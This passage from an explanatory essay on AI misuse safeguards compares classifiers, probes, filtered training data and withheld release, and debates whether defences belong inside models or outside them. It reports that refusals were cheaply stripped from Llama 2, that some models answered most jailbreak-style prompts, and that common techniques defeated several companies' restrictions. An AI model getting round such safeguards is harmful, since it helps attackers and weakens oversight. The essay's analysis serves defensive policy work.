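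| Classifiers | Block requests and answers, and alert staff | Absent unless the user chooses to run them |
| Probes | Do the same, with less computing | Absent unless the user chooses to run them |
| Filtered training data | The model lacks some knowledge | The gap remains, though further training can fill it |
| Withheld release | Only chosen customers have access | Nobody outside has the files, unless someone steals them |

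Researchers showed in 2023 that they could remove most refusals from the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Some open-weight models refuse few requests to begin with. GovConExec reported that in a 2025 test by CAISI, DeepSeek's models responded to 94% of malicious prompts designed to get around refusals, compared with 8% for American models.

Of the safeguards built into a model, filtering the training data lasts longest. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, and the UK AI Security Institute trained several fairly small models from scratch, some of them without documents related to biological weapons. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training and did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities. The filtered models still lacked dangerous biological knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens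 of biological text, far more than earlier safeguards had survived. However, they could use dangerous information supplied with a question.

Filtering training data suits biology better than computer security. A programming assistant can do without most of the literature on enhancing viruses, but it can't fix a security flaw without understanding how flaws work. It is also unclear whether developers who want the best open model will give up any knowledge voluntarily, and a single unfiltered model is enough for anyone who wants one.

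Nobody can recall or restrict an open-weight model once it is released, so testing before release ought to matter most for these models. But American officials told companies in August 2026 that the White House's voluntary testing programme would not include them, according to PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models*, which attributes this to Reuters. The programme would therefore cover only models whose providers can still fix problems after release.

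### Where should the defence be?

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor observe that a phishing email can consist entirely of harmless text. The danger is in the link and the sender's purpose, which the model may not have access to. Email providers and browsers handle the link, so they are better placed to block it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they extend this reasoning to advanced AI and argue that the main defences against misuse should lie outside the model. Security teams, for example, can use the same AI to find flaws before attackers do, and fix them.

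The GAO tests fit this view, since common techniques defeated all four companies' restrictions. The NCSC's finding that established good practice could have prevented nearly all of the AI-assisted attacks it had seen by November also fits. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) had already warned that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, even with safeguards.

One reply is that models now get much more context than they did in 2024. When an agent spends three hours breaking into a company, the conversation contains the victim's name, the stolen passwords and every command. A monitor can often recognize that as an attack, though sometimes too late. A penetration tester's session may look the same as a real attack. For a single question or email, Narayanan and Kapoor's point holds about as well as it did in 2024.

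A more serious objection is that some harms have no good defence once someone has misused a model. An email filter can easily stop a phishing message, but hospitals have no comparable way to stop an epidemic. Screening DNA orders is the nearest equivalent, and it has large gaps. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that governments should close those gaps, but that doesn't show that restrictions on models are unnecessary in the meantime.

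Anderljung and Hazell's conditions for restricting a capability deal with this, because they allow for harms that later measures can't stop. Their Misuse-Use Tradeoff can be applied to the probe's results on isolated requests. The probe was about 14 times as likely to flag a harmful request as a harmless one (78.7 ÷ 5.73). If one security request in 1,000 is harmful, blocking flagged requests is worthwhile only if a harmful request does more than about 73 times as much damage as a harmless one does good. Help with stealing a company's payment records would easily exceed that threshold, but help with scanning a single website for weaknesses probably would not.

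GAO's bombing scenario is a harder case under their conditions. The information was already public, and police have other chances to notice a plot, such as a tip from a relative, which are reasons to log and refer such requests. But hardly any honest user needs a chatbot's help to choose a place to bomb, so refusing does little harm. A provider can reasonably refuse these requests as long as it also logs and refers them.

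Hassan draws a stronger conclusion from the tests, saying that unless Congress acts, it is only a matter of time before someone uses AI to plan and carry out a major attack. Someone who agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the same results and spend the money on bomb squads, grid security and the detectives who would handle referrals.

Part of the disagreement is about speed. The time British experts needed to get past safeguards against biological misuse rose from minutes to hours in six months, so requiring continued improvement in safeguards could achieve a lot on hosted models. But work from the experts' institute suggests that open-weight models trail the best ones by only four to six months. Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is close to what Toner recommends, because it used a temporary lead to give defenders time to fix their software. The benefit depends on how many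 organizations installed the fixes before attackers had a comparable model.
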